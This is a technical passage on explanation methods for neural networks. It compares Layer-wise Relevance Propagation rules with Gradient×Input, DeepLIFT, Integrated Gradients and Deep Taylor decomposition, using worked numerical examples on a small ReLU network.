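**A linear unit at exactly zero.** If we replace h₂ with a linear unit and move the input to (3, 1), the inputs contribute −3 and 3 to h₂, so h₂ = 0. Then h₁ = 6 − 1 = 5 and y₁ = 10. Since h₂ contributes nothing to y₁, LRP-0 gives it no relevance, and the inputs receive only the 12 and −2 that come through h₁. But the derivative of y₁ with respect to h₂ is still −1, so Gradient×Input includes the paths through h₂ and gives the inputs 15 and −5.

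Both maps sum to 10 because their differences, 3 and −3, cancel. These differences are the relevance on the two paths through h₂. If x₂ is 0.99 or 1.01 instead of 1, the two methods agree again, so they disagree only at isolated inputs. The disagreement also requires nonzero contributions that cancel. When a linear unit is zero because all its inputs are zero, both methods assign those inputs zero. Gibaru and Nyiri call the condition sharp, meaning the theorem fails without it. A ReLU has no derivative at zero, but software usually sets it to 0, which agrees with LRP-0.

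### Other activation functions

The induction step used only one property of the activation function, the value of x_j / z_j. Without that property, it proves a more general theorem, which Ancona and colleagues published. For any activation function, the LRP-0 relevance of an input is

R_i = x_i · Σ_paths (product of the weights) · (product of f(z)/z over the units on the path).

LRP-0 is Gradient×Input with f′(z) replaced by f(z)/z in the chain rule. Ancona and colleagues state this as a theorem for LRP-ε, assuming that ε is small enough to ignore. If it isn't, the factor at each unit is f(z) / (z + ε · sign(z)).

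The ratio f(z)/z is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (z, f(z)), while f′(z) is the slope of the curve at that point. If the two are equal for all positive z, then f(z)/z is constant there, because its derivative, (f′(z) − f(z)/z)/z, is zero. The same holds for negative z. So the match with Gradient×Input is guaranteed only for functions that follow one straight line from the origin on each side of zero. Both the ReLU and the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a small slope, do this.

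Shrikumar and colleagues claim that LRP-0 matches Gradient×Input for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. A ReLU capped at 6 is piecewise linear, but at z = 8 it has f(z)/z = 0.75 and f′(z) = 0, so LRP-0 passes relevance through the unit and Gradient×Input does not.

The table compares the two slopes for smooth activation functions. Softplus, log(1 + exp(z)), is a smooth version of the ReLU.

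| Function | z | f(z)/z (LRP-0) | f′(z) (Gradient×Input) |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | 1 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| tanh | 3 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
| sigmoid | 0.01 | 50.2 | 0.25 |
| sigmoid | −0.01 | −49.8 | 0.25 |
| softplus | 0.01 | 69.8 | 0.50 |
| softplus | −0.01 | −68.8 | 0.50 |

For tanh, the ratio always lies between 0 and 1, and it tends to f′(0) = 1 as z tends to 0. It differs clearly from the gradient in saturated units, where the activation is large but the curve is nearly flat. If both hidden units of the example network use tanh, their activations at (2, 1) are 0.995 and 0.762, and y₁ = 1.23. LRP-0 gives the inputs 4.18 and −2.95, which sum to 1.23. Gradient×Input gives 0.92 and −1.28, which sum to −0.36, so the first input has the larger effect under LRP-0 and the second has the larger effect under Gradient×Input. Although h₁ contributes most of the output, it adds little to the gradient because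 a small change in the input hardly changes h₁.

The sigmoid and softplus are worse suited to LRP-0 because f(0) isn't zero. When a sigmoid unit's sum is close to 0, its activation is about 0.5, so it can have sizeable relevance even though LRP-0 divides by a sum that is almost zero. Suppose h₂ is a sigmoid unit and the input is (3, 1.01). Its contributions are −3 and 3.03, and its activation is 0.507. LRP-0 gives it a relevance of −0.507 and multiplies this by shares of −100 and 101, so x₁ receives 50.7 and x₂ receives −51.3 from h₂. At (3, 0.99), the messages are −49.3 and 48.8. Lowering x₂ by 0.02 reverses both signs, but changes the activation of h₂ by only 0.015.

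Ancona and colleagues saw the consequences in small convolutional networks that they trained on handwritten digits. With sigmoid or softplus units, LRP-ε concentrated relevance on a few pixels and produced no meaningful map, although the networks classified more than 98% of test digits correctly. They suggest that the cause is the ratio f(z)/z, which would grow without limit if not for ε. They offer this explanation as speculation, but the arithmetic above supports it.

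Many newer networks use GELU, a smooth function that passes through the origin, so the ratio f(z)/z stays finite. This ratio differs from GELU's derivative, however, and Gibaru and Nyiri found that LRP-0 and Gradient×Input no longer agree on a trained GELU network.

The theorem also gives a simple way to implement LRP for any activation function. Ancona and colleagues replace the derivative of each nonlinearity with f(z) / (z + ε) in the backpropagation code. Their listing omits the sign of z, so for negative z the added ε moves the denominator toward zero instead of away from it. Arras and colleagues change the forward pass instead, computing each activation as z · [f(z)/z] and treating the bracketed ratio as a constant. The activation stays the same, but automatic differentiation now returns f(z)/z as its derivative. Their implementation of a variant of LRP for transformers uses the same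 technique and ran 1.5 to 2 times as fast as a toolbox that overrides the backward pass of every layer.

### DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients also use modified gradients, but they measure relevance against a baseline input x̄. Let z̄ be the sum that a unit has at the baseline. Under DeepLIFT's Rescale rule, the version that Ancona and colleagues analyse, the relevance of input i is x_i − x̄_i times a gradient in which each f′(z) becomes

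(f(z) − f(z̄)) / (z − z̄).

This is the average slope of f between the two sums. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient of the whole network instead, over the straight line from the baseline to the input:

R_i = (x_i − x̄_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂y_c/∂x_i (x̄ + t(x − x̄)) dt.

For networks of weighted sums and activation functions, both methods give relevances that sum to y_c(x) − y_c(x̄).

If the baseline is zero, the network has no biases, and f(0) = 0, as for the ReLU and tanh, then every sum and activation is zero at the baseline. The DeepLIFT factor becomes (f(z) − 0)/(z − 0) = f(z)/z, and Ancona and colleagues conclude that DeepLIFT and LRP-0 are then equivalent. The two methods' messages are also the same, because DeepLIFT's formula for splitting relevance at each neuron reduces to LRP-0.

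Agreement with Integrated Gradients requires further conditions. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive t multiplies every sum in the network by t. No unit switches on or off along the line from zero to the input x, so the gradient is constant and its average equals its value at x. All four methods then give the same input relevances at any depth. With tanh, LRP-0 and Integrated Gradients are guaranteed to agree only when there is one hidden layer. In that case, each hidden unit's sum grows in proportion to t, and the average of f′(tz) over t from 0 to 1 is f(z)/z, where f is tanh and z is the unit's sum at x. In deeper tanh networks, LRP-0 still equals DeepLIFT, but Integrated Gradients generally differs.

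Biases break the agreement, though not always. The table shows what happens when h₁ in the example network, again with ReLUs, has a bias.

| Bias on h₁ | y₁ | LRP-0: inputs | LRP-0: bias | DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | (10, −5) | −2 | (7.33, −4.33) |
| 0 | 5 | (10, −5) | 0 | (10, −5) |
| +1 | 7 | (10, −5) | 2 | (10, −5) |

With a bias of −1, the sum at h₁ is −1 at the baseline and 2 at the input. The activation rises from 0 to 2 while the sum rises by 3, so the DeepLIFT factor is 2/3. The inputs receive relevances of 2/3 × 8 + 2 = 7.33 and 2/3 × (−2) − 3 = −4.33. For Integrated Gradients, the sum at h₁ is 3t − 1 along the line from the baseline to the input. The unit is active for t above 1/3, which is two thirds of the line, so the factor and relevances are the same.

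With a bias of +1, h₁ is active all the way from the baseline to the input, so both factors are 1. The relevances sum to 5, which is the output at the input (7) minus the output at the baseline (2). So in this network, a bias changes the comparison only if it makes a unit switch on or off between the baseline and the input.

Where the methods differ, they treat the bias differently. LRP-0 assigns −2 to the bias and does not adjust the inputs' relevance for it. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients have no separate term for the bias, so they include its effect in the attributions of the inputs that offset it. Their attributions sum to 3, which is the total a user needs to explain how the input changed the output relative to the baseline. LRP-0 directly gives the terms of the active linear function, y₁ = 5x₁ − 5x₂ − 2, for users who want those instead.

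In the example network, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients always agree for the same baseline, because it has only one hidden layer. Stacking two switching units separates them. Let

a = ReLU(x₁ − 1) and y = ReLU(a + x₂ − 1),

with the input (2, 1) and a zero baseline, so a = 1 and y = 1. Both sums run from −1 to 1, so DeepLIFT assigns each unit a factor of 1/2. The inputs receive 2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.5 and 1 × 1/2 = 0.5. On the straight line, a switches on at t = 1/2 and y at t = 2/3. The gradient is nonzero only in the last third, when both are active, so Integrated Gradients gives 2/3 and 1/3. DeepLIFT multiplies two averages where Integrated Gradients averages the product. LRP-0 assigns 2 and 1 to the inputs and −1 to each bias. These are three different answers for a network with two ReLUs, and each adds up to the output of 1.

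Ancona and colleagues tested how close the methods are on trained networks. They set random groups of input features to zero, recorded the drop in the output, and correlated it with the total relevance each method gave the group. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients behaved very similarly on image classifiers and on a shallow text classifier, so DeepLIFT could serve as a faster approximation of Integrated Gradients. All the methods agreed on the text classifier, which was close to linear. This is expected from another of their theorems, since on a linear model each method gives every feature its own term in the sum.

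The approximation failed on a recurrent network whose gates multiply activations together. Ancona and colleagues give the example of ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂), which equals 1 at (2, 1). Their formulation of DeepLIFT keeps the ordinary derivative of the product, so it gives each input 1, for a total of 2. Integrated Gradients gives 0.75 and 0.25. Shrikumar and colleagues had proposed a separate rule for products in 2016, which splits the joint effect evenly, giving each input 0.5.

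Shrikumar and colleagues developed DeepLIFT because they considered gradients misleading at inactive units. In their example, a ReLU has an activation of 2 when both inputs are zero. Changing both inputs to −1 switches it off, and the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The gradient is then zero, so Gradient×Input and LRP-0 assign nothing to either input. DeepLIFT assigns them −0.13 and −0.27, which account for the whole fall. Shrikumar and colleagues also trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contain two particular patterns. In the one sequence they show, DeepLIFT highlights both patterns and Gradient×Input misses one, though a single example does not establish how often this happens. The network used leaky units with learned slopes, for which LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input, so LRP-0 would have missed the same pattern.

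A drawback of DeepLIFT's approach is that it depends on the baseline. Ancona and colleagues defend zero as the usual choice but call it arbitrary, and they point out that a feature's actual measured value can equal the baseline. In their digit images, the background is −1 and the strokes are 1, so a baseline of zero is a uniform grey that appears in neither.

### Jumps when a ReLU switches on

The gradient of a ReLU network is constant within a region of inputs and changes abruptly where a unit switches, so LRP-0 relevances jump there too. In the original example network, which has ReLUs and no biases, the sum at h₂ is −3 + 3x₂ when x₁ is fixed at 3, so h₂ switches on as x₂ rises above 1.

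| x₂ | h₂ | y₁ | LRP-0 relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0 | 10.02 | (12, −1.98) |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | (12, −2) |
| 1.01 | 0.03 | 9.95 | (15, −5.05) |

Between the last two rows, the output changes by 0.05, but each input relevance changes by about 3. This happens because of how h₂ divides its relevance. At x₂ = 1.01, h₂ has a relevance of only −0.03. x₁ and x₂ contribute −3 and 3.03 to h₂, which almost cancel, so their shares are −100 and 101, and h₂ passes 3 to x₁ and −3.03 to x₂. Closer to the switch, the relevance shrinks and the shares grow at the same rate. Gibaru and Nyiri describe the result as a product of the form 0 · ∞ with a finite limit.

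They give a formula for the jump. If v is the only unit at its switching point and does not win any max-pooling comparison, the relevance of input i changes by

Δ_i = x_i · (∂z_v/∂x_i) · (∂y_c/∂x_v)

when v switches on. In the example, Δ₁ = 3 × (−1) × (−1) = 3 and Δ₂ = 1 × 3 × (−1) = −3. The jumps always sum to zero if biases are included, since the output itself is continuous. Their size depends on the contributions that cancel at v and on the weights above it, and it doesn't shrink with the perturbation. An arbitrarily small change in the image can therefore move a fixed amount of relevance from one pixel to another. A trained network has many units close to switching, and Gibaru and Nyiri found that slight noise disturbed the LRP-0 map of an image classifier more than the maps of the other rules they tested.

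The choice of ε also has its clearest effect at the jump. Under LRP-ε, the factor at h₂ is z/(z + ε) for positive z, which rises smoothly from 0 and reaches one half at z = ε, so the jump becomes a slope roughly ε wide. If ε is tiny and serves only to prevent division by zero, the slope is so steep that in practice it differs little from the jump.

DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline jump in the same place, because without biases they equal LRP-0 on this network. A bias on h₂ would remove their jump. The sum z̄ at the baseline would then be nonzero, so the DeepLIFT factor would approach the same value from both sides of the switch, 0 if the bias is negative and 1 if it is positive. LRP-0 would still jump, because its factor at an active ReLU is 1 whatever the bias.

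Max-pooling causes a different kind of jump, which no propagation rule avoids. If y = max(x₁, x₂) and both inputs are close to 1, all the relevance goes to the larger one, and a tiny change in the inputs can move it from one to the other.

The z+ rule, by contrast, is continuous at the ReLU switch. It gives (10.02, 0) and (9.95, 0) on the two sides of x₂ = 1. Its shares always lie between 0 and 1, so a unit with vanishing relevance can't send large messages of opposite sign.

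## Rules that separate positive from negative contributions

LRP-0 divides by the signed sum z_j, in which positive and negative contributions can nearly cancel. The z+, αβ and γ rules avoid or limit this cancellation by treating the two signs differently.

To compare these rules, let P_j be the sum of the positive contributions to neuron j, and let N_j be the sum of the absolute values of its negative contributions. With the bias counted as neuron 0, z_j = P_j − N_j.

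### Reasons for treating the signs differently

At the input (3, 1.01), where the contributions to h₂ almost cancel, LRP-0 gives x₁ and x₂ shares of −100 and 101. The αβ rule divides the positive contributions by P_j and the negative ones by N_j, so nothing cancels in either denominator. With α = 2 and β = 1, it gives shares of −1 and 2. The z+ rule gives 0 and 1, and the γ rule with γ = 1 gives −0.98 and 1.98.

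Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, trained a small dense network on handwritten digits with uneven grey backgrounds. It classified 91% of the validation images correctly, but they judged its LRP-0 maps unrepresentative and attributed this to small sums. Becking, Dreyer and colleagues (2021), in *ECQx*, connect poor LRP-0 maps to gradient shattering, where gradients tend to become noisier as networks get deeper. LRP-0 shares this noise because it equals Gradient×Input on ReLU networks. According to them, the αβ rule reduces the noise.

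A ReLU unit is active only if P_j is larger than N_j, so its positive contributions switch it on, which is a reason to favour them. The z+ rule keeps only these contributions, and it also follows from a Taylor expansion of each neuron's relevance.

The z+ rule discards negative contributions, so when it explains y₁, the unit h₂ gets no relevance even though it lowered the output. Becking and colleagues used relevance to decide which weights to preserve when compressing a network. They point out that with β = 0, parts of the network that contribute only negatively may receive no relevance, so they chose α = 2 and β = 1 for the convolutional layers. Samek and colleagues recommend the same setting for heatmaps because it can show evidence against the class.

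The table gives the results for y₁ = 5 at the usual input (2, 1).

| Rule | Relevance of h₁ and h₂ | Relevance of x₁ and x₂ | Sum of absolute input relevances |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (γ = 0) | 6, −1 | 10, −5 | 15 |
| γ = 0.25 | 5.77, −0.77 | 8.09, −3.09 | 11.18 |
| γ = 1 | 5.45, −0.45 | 6.46, −1.46 | 7.92 |
| γ = 10 | 5.08, −0.08 | 5.20, −0.20 | 5.40 |
| z+ | 5, 0 | 5, 0 | 5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 10, −5 | 25, −20 | 45 |

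For example, with γ = 1 the weights 2 and −1 into y₁ become 4 and −1, so the contributions become 12 and −1, and their shares are 12/11 and −1/11. In the layer below, the shares are 8/7 and −1/7 at h₁, and −1/2 and 3/2 at h₂. The input x₁ therefore receives 5.45 × 8/7 + (−0.45) × (−1/2) = 6.46.

All six maps sum to 5, but the ratio of x₁ to x₂ differs in each, so no two have the same ranking in the strict sense.

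Negative contributions still have an indirect effect under z+, because they lower the activations. Gibaru and Nyiri show that on ReLU networks, applying z+ is also equivalent to multiplying the input by the result of a modified backward pass. With non-negative activations, this pass sets negative weights to zero and replaces the derivative of each active ReLU with (P_j − N_j)/P_j, the fraction of the positive input that remains after subtracting the negative input. In the example, this fraction is 3/4 at h₁, and the linear output y₁ gets a factor of the same form, 5/6. The relevance of x₁ is then 2 × 2 × 3/4 × 2 × 5/6 = 5, as in the table.

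### When the rules coincide

| Rules | Agreement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| αβ with α = 1, β = 0, and z+ | Same messages | Same treatment of biases and of zero denominators |
| γ = 0 and LRP-0 | Same messages | Same treatment of biases |
| γ → ∞ and z+ | Same messages in the limit | Also non-negative activations, and a positive contribution at every neuron that holds relevance |
| Excitation Backprop and z+ | Same messages if the starts are equal, same ranking if they differ by a positive factor | Non-negative activations, same treatment of biases and of zero denominators |

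Setting α = 1 and β = 0 removes the second term of the αβ rule and leaves the z+ formula. Both rules use (x_i w_ij)⁺, so with these values they agree even if some activations are negative.

**γ and z+.** If all activations are non-negative, adding γ times the positive part of each weight multiplies every positive contribution by 1 + γ and leaves the negative ones alone. The share of neuron i becomes

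K_ij = ((1 + γ)(z_ij)⁺ + (z_ij)⁻) / ((1 + γ)P_j − N_j).

At γ = 0 this is LRP-0. As γ grows, the terms with 1 + γ dominate and the share tends to (z_ij)⁺/P_j, which is z+. The difference from z+ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/γ. In the example, x₂ has a relevance of −0.20 at γ = 10 and −0.02 at γ = 100.

Increasing γ moves the rule smoothly from LRP-0 to z+ only if z_j is positive, as it is at every active ReLU. If z_j is negative, the denominator can reach zero. For example, the output e = −h₁ + 2h₂ from the discussion of start conditions has contributions of −3 and 2, so the denominator is 2(1 + γ) − 3, which is negative for γ below 0.5, zero at 0.5 and positive above it. Starting from e = −1, LRP-0 gives h₁ and h₂ relevances of −3 and 2, whereas γ = 1 gives 3 and −4. In general, the signs flip when γ passes N_j/P_j − 1. Above this value, as with z+, positive relevance means support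 only if the start is positive.

Zhang and colleagues proposed **Excitation Backprop** in 2016 as a probabilistic process. It splits values among inputs in the same proportions as z+ when activations are non-negative, but it starts from a probability. Starting with probability 1 on y₁, it gives (1, 0), which is the z+ map divided by 5.

The last two equivalences fail when activations can be negative. Suppose a unit has inputs −1 and −3 with weights 2 and −1. Its contributions are −2 and 3, which sum to 1. The z+ rule assigns everything to the second input, whose contribution is positive. The Excitation Backprop formula uses only the positive weight, so it assigns everything to the first input, whose contribution is negative. The γ rule has a similar problem. At γ = 0.5 the modified contributions are −3 and 3, so the denominator is zero, and at γ = 1 the shares are 4 and −3, which have the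 wrong signs. As γ grows, the shares tend to 1 and 0, the Excitation Backprop result. Zhang and colleagues assumed non-negative activations, which ReLU layers guarantee, but standardised inputs and the outputs of units such as tanh or GELU can be negative.

Samek and colleagues leave the bias out of the z+ denominator and equate the result with Excitation Backprop. In *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) add the positive part of the bias to the denominator and also call the result equivalent to Excitation Backprop. The two versions agree if no bias is positive, but not in general. If h₁ has a bias of +1, then y₂ = 5. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs receive 3.2 and 1, and the bias receives 0.8. Without it, the inputs receive 4 and 1. The two versions therefore divide relevance between the inputs in different proportions,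 which can change their ranking. With a bias of −1, both versions give 2 and 1.

### Where the αβ rule fails to conserve

With α − β = 1, the αβ rule conserves relevance only if every neuron that holds relevance receives both positive and negative contributions. Samek et al. and Becking et al. present α − β = 1 as the condition that makes the rule conservative, and Gibaru and Nyiri observe that the literature leaves the assumption about contributions implicit.

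The output y₂ = h₁ + h₂ = 4 has no negative contribution. With α = 2 and β = 1, the shares of h₁ and h₂ are 2 × 3/4 and 2 × 1/4, so they receive 6 and 2, twice the starting value in total. Both hidden units have contributions of both signs and pass on exactly what they hold:

- x₁: 6 × 2 + 2 × (−1) = 10
- x₂: 6 × (−1) + 2 × 2 = −2

The inputs sum to 8 instead of 4. In general, a neuron with only positive contributions passes on α times its relevance.

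If a neuron has only negative contributions, its shares add up to −β. For a third output y₃ = −h₁ − h₂ = −4, the rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives h₁ and h₂ relevances of 3 and 1, which add up to 4 instead of −4. With β = 0, as in the z+ rule, the relevance disappears.

Average pooling after a ReLU layer is a common case with no negative contributions, because it acts like a convolution with equal positive weights on nonnegative inputs. Applying the αβ rule with α = 2 there doubles the relevance.

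When all contributions to neuron j have the same sign, Gibaru and Nyiri repair the αβ rule by normalising over that one group. If all contributions are positive, neuron i gets the share (z_ij)⁺/P_j, whatever α and β are. If all are negative, it gets the size of its contribution divided by N_j. In both cases the shares add up to 1. For y₂, the hidden units receive 3 and 1, and the inputs receive 5 and −1, which sum to 4. For y₃, the hidden units receive −3 and −1. LRP-0 and the γ rule give the same shares at these two outputs, because the contributions to each output all have the same sign and so are weighted equally.

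If the activations are non-negative, γ has no effect at a neuron without positive contributions, so the γ rule equals LRP-0 there. As γ goes to infinity, the rule therefore approaches the repaired version of z+, which conserves relevance, rather than the original z+.

For y₂, the failure happens at the output, so it only doubles the map, from (5, −1) to (10, −2). Lower in the network, it also changes the proportions. Gibaru and Nyiri give an example with an output of 6, in which one input also connects directly to the output. A hidden unit with contributions of 2, 1 and 1 has a relevance of 12. The original rule passes on 24, and once the direct connection is included, the two inputs and the bias receive 6 each, for a total of 18. The repaired rule gives them 0, 3 and 3, which add up to the output of 6.

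The failure can be large in a trained network. ConvNeXt-Tiny, a 2022 image classifier, uses GELU units and residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Its hidden values take both signs. On 200 photographs, Gibaru and Nyiri found that z+ lost a median of 45% of the output. The losses occurred at residual sums where both contributions were negative. The repaired z+ conserved the output.

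### Growth of absolute relevance

Conservation fixes the sum of the relevances but not their sizes. Under the αβ rule, a neuron with contributions of both signs passes α|R_j| through the positive contributions and β|R_j| through the negative ones, so the total size of its messages is (α + β)|R_j|. With α = 2 and β = 1, the factor α + β is 3. In the example, the total absolute relevance grows from 5 at the output to 15 in the hidden layer and 45 at the inputs.

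Gibaru and Nyiri prove that, under the repaired rule, the absolute input relevances sum to at most |y_c| (α + β)^L, where L is the length of the longest path. The example reaches this bound, since α + β = 3 and 5 × 3² = 45. Because the relevances must still sum to 5, the positive and negative totals become closer in relative size with each layer. When the bound is reached with α + β = 3 and a positive output, the positive relevances sum to (3^L + 1)/2 times the output and the negative relevances to −(3^L − 1)/2 times the output. At a depth of five layers, these totals would be 122 and −121 times the output.

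Growth stays below the bound when messages of opposite sign cancel at a neuron, or when a neuron has contributions of only one sign. With the repaired rule at α = 2 and β = 1, Gibaru and Nyiri measured a median absolute total of 21 times the output on ConvNeXt-Tiny. In their tests on VGG-16, an older ReLU network, there seems to have been hardly any growth. On average, biases absorbed 32% of the output and 20% of the pixel relevance was negative, which corresponds to an absolute total of about 1.1 times the output.

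The other rules have different growth factors. For z+ the factor is never above 1. For LRP-0 it is (P_j + N_j)/|P_j − N_j|, which has no upper limit when the contributions nearly cancel. For the γ rule with non-negative activations, it is

((1 + γ)P_j + N_j) / ((1 + γ)P_j − N_j),

which stays below (2 + γ)/γ at an active ReLU because N_j is smaller than P_j. The limit is 9 for γ = 0.25 and 3 for γ = 1. So at an active ReLU, γ = 1 never amplifies relevance more than α = 2 and β = 1 do, and it approaches a factor of 3 only when the contributions almost cancel. The αβ rule applies that factor at every neuron with contributions of both signs.

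### Fixed shares and jumps

The αβ rule assigns −βR_j to the negative contributions as a group, however small they are. If h₂ contributed −0.001 to y₁ instead of −1, it would still receive a negative relevance about as large in magnitude as the whole output.

For this reason, the αβ rule can jump when a ReLU switches on. Gibaru and Nyiri show that, as long as no input is zero, this happens only if the unit brings the first contribution of its sign to some neuron above it. This is the case when h₂, the only negative contributor to y₁, switches on just above the input (3, 1). The repaired rule with α = 2 and β = 1 gives

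- (20, −10) at x₂ = 1
- (49.75, −39.80) at x₂ = 1.01

LRP-0 jumps at the same point, but by only about 3 for each input. The γ rule with γ = 1 does not jump, moving only from (10.91, −0.91) to (10.90, −0.95), because it weights a negative contribution by its size. If we explain y₂ instead, the αβ rule is continuous there, because h₂ becomes a second positive contributor, alongside h₁.

In a wide layer, a neuron usually already has contributions of both signs, so one more unit switching on makes little difference. The jump is mainly a risk at neurons with few active inputs.

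### Node-wise weights

Gibaru and Nyiri generalise the repaired rule by giving each neuron its own α_j and β_j, which may depend on the input. In the sign convention used here, α_j − β_j = 1, and a neuron with contributions of both signs uses the shares

K_ij = α_j (z_ij)⁺/P_j + β_j (z_ij)⁻/N_j.

The plus sign is correct because (z_ij)⁻ is already negative and N_j is positive. If one group is empty, the rule normalises only the other, as before. The rule conserves relevance for any weights that satisfy the constraint, and most of the rules above are special cases of it.

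| Rule | α_j | β_j |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | P_j/(P_j − N_j) | N_j/(P_j − N_j) |
| γ (non-negative activations) | (1 + γ)P_j/((1 + γ)P_j − N_j) | N_j/((1 + γ)P_j − N_j) |
| z+ | 1 | 0 |
| αβ | α | β |

Gibaru and Nyiri list LRP-0, z+ and αβ as special cases of the family. The γ row follows from the share formula given earlier. LRP-ε doesn't belong to the family because it absorbs relevance.

The table compares the rules at a single neuron. The αβ rule uses the same weights at every neuron, while the weights in LRP-0 and the γ rule depend on the ratio of P_j to N_j. At y₁, where the contributions are 6 and −1, β_j is 1/5 under LRP-0 and 1/11 under the γ rule with γ = 1. At h₂, where the contributions are 3 and −2, β_j is 2 under LRP-0 and 1/2 under the γ rule with the same γ.

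Gibaru and Nyiri also propose setting α_j to the neuron's activation divided by the largest activation in its layer, so that a more active neuron passes more of its relevance to its positive contributions. The idea comes from Hebb's principle, which favours connections between neurons that are active together, but they limit the analogy to how relevance is split. With non-negative activations, α_j lies between 0 and 1, so β_j = α_j − 1 is zero or negative. When β_j is negative, it falls outside the range β ≥ 0, and negative contributions receive a positive share of the relevance.

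For y₂ in the example, h₁ and h₂ hold relevances of 3 and 1. The most active unit is h₁, so α_j = 1 there, and all its relevance goes to x₁. At h₂, α_j = 1/3, so x₂ receives 1/3 and x₁ receives 2/3. The map is (3.67, 0.33), compared with (3, 1) under z+. Most of the relevance of h₂ goes to x₁, even though x₁ reduced h₂. Bach and colleagues used their absolute-value counterexample to warn against this kind of result. Users of the new rule therefore can't read positive relevance as support for the output, although the rule had the highest faithfulness score of those that Gibaru and Nyiri tested on ConvNeXt-Tiny.

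### Relative LRP

Small denominators can also be avoided without separating the signs. The Relative LRP rule, which Nyiri and Gibaru proposed in 2025, simply leaves out the division by z_j. In a fully connected layer, neuron j sends neuron i the message

x_i w_ij R_j / M_j,

where M_j is the number of neurons that feed j. Convolutional layers need a further factor for the fraction of the next layer's neurons that i feeds. The rule has no parameters to tune.

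Starting from y₁ = 5, h₁ receives 6 × 5/2 = 15 and h₂ receives −1 × 5/2 = −2.5. The inputs receive

- x₁: (4 × 15 + (−2) × (−2.5))/2 = 32.5
- x₂: (−1 × 15 + 3 × (−2.5))/2 = −11.25

These sum to 21.25, so the rule does not conserve relevance. Nyiri and Gibaru say that conservation holds up to a multiplicative factor, but any nonzero total equals the output times some factor. Here the factor is 4.25, and it depends on the input. Doubling both inputs doubles the output but multiplies the map by 8, so the factor becomes 17. The user therefore can't compare the sizes of relevances from two different images without rescaling the maps.

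The relevance of x₁ is also now 2.9 times that of x₂ in absolute value, instead of twice as under LRP-0. This is because, in a fully connected ReLU network, relative LRP multiplies the LRP-0 relevance of each path by the activations of the hidden units along it and by a constant common to all paths of the same map. Compared with LRP-0, this triples the weight of the paths through h₁ relative to those through h₂. When a unit has just switched on, its activation is near zero, so its paths carry almost no relevance and the map doesn't jump.

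The two branches of a residual block can produce relevances on very different scales, which caused visible artefacts in the maps. Nyiri and Gibaru therefore rescale each branch so that its relevances have the same sum at the start of the block as at the end. The rescaling divides by the branch's total, which may be close to zero, so small denominators can occur again at this one step.

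## Deep Taylor decomposition and the choice of root point

Many rules conserve relevance, so conservation can't justify choosing one over another. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, considered the choice mainly heuristic and set out to derive the rules. Their framework applies a Taylor expansion to the relevance of each neuron. It yields the z+ rule for ReLU units with non-negative inputs, and later work cited it as the theoretical foundation of LRP. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, argue that the framework can justify virtually any other explanation.

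### Expanding a function at a root point

Let f(x) be a non-negative score that is zero when an image does not contain a certain object. A root point x̃ is a nearby input with f(x̃) = 0. Expanding f to first order at x̃ gives

f(x) ≈ Σ_i ∂f/∂x_i(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i),

and the terms of the sum serve as the relevances of the pixels. Ideally, the root point is the same image without the object. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph in which they blur out a building. Only the building's pixels differ between the two images, so only they receive relevance.

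Such a point is hard to find for a whole network, because the search is slow and can fail when the problem is not convex. The first-order terms may also leave out much of the output. Montavon and colleagues trained networks to output 100 if an image contained a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor digit, and 0 otherwise. When they expanded the whole network at a nearby point with a low score, the sum of the relevances differed from the output by 24.5 on average for a network with one hidden layer, and by 14.7 for a deeper one.

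Deep Taylor decomposition expands one neuron at a time. It treats the relevance R_j as a function of the activations x_i in the layer below, chooses a root point x̃ for that function, and reads each first-order term as a message:

message from j to i = ∂R_j/∂x_i(x̃) · (x_i − x̃_i).

Each neuron j has its own root point. Adding up the messages gives R_i, which becomes the function to expand in the next layer down.

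Montavon and colleagues want the resulting map to be conservative and to contain no negative values. They point out that different maps can have both properties, such as one that gives every pixel an equal share of the relevance and one that gives all of it to the first pixel. The choice of root point must therefore determine which map the method produces.

### Deriving the z+ rule

The derivation is exact for a network with one layer of ReLU units whose activations are added up, such as y₂ = h₁ + h₂ in the example network. Activations can't be negative, so the only root of y₂ is h₁ = h₂ = 0. Expanding there gives each hidden unit a relevance equal to its activation, 3 and 1. For an active unit j, the function to expand next is therefore

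R_j = max(0, Σ_i x_i w_ij + b_j).

To find a root, start at the input x and move to x̃ = x − tv, where v is a search direction. The unit's sum falls from z_j to z_j − t Σ_k v_k w_kj and reaches zero at t = z_j / Σ_k v_k w_kj. Up to that point the unit is linear with gradient w_ij, so the message to neuron i is

w_ij (x_i − x̃_i) = w_ij · t · v_i = (v_i w_ij / Σ_k v_k w_kj) · R_j.

The search direction alone determines the shares, and they add up to 1 for any direction that reaches a root.

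For the z+ rule, v_i equals x_i if w_ij is positive and 0 otherwise. The search shrinks the inputs with positive weights by the same fraction and leaves the others unchanged. With non-negative inputs, v_i w_ij equals the positive contribution (z_ij)⁺, so the shares are those of the z+ rule.

At the input (2, 1), the search direction for h₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ is (2, 0). Points on the search line have the form (2 − 2t, 1), where h₁ equals 3 − 4t. This is zero at t = 3/4, so the root point is (0.5, 1). The message to x₁ is 2 × (2 − 0.5) = 3, and x₂ receives nothing because its value is the same at the input and the root point. For h₂ = −x₁ + 3x₂, the root point is (2, 0.67), and x₂ receives 1. The map for y₂ is therefore (3, 1), which matches the z+ rule.

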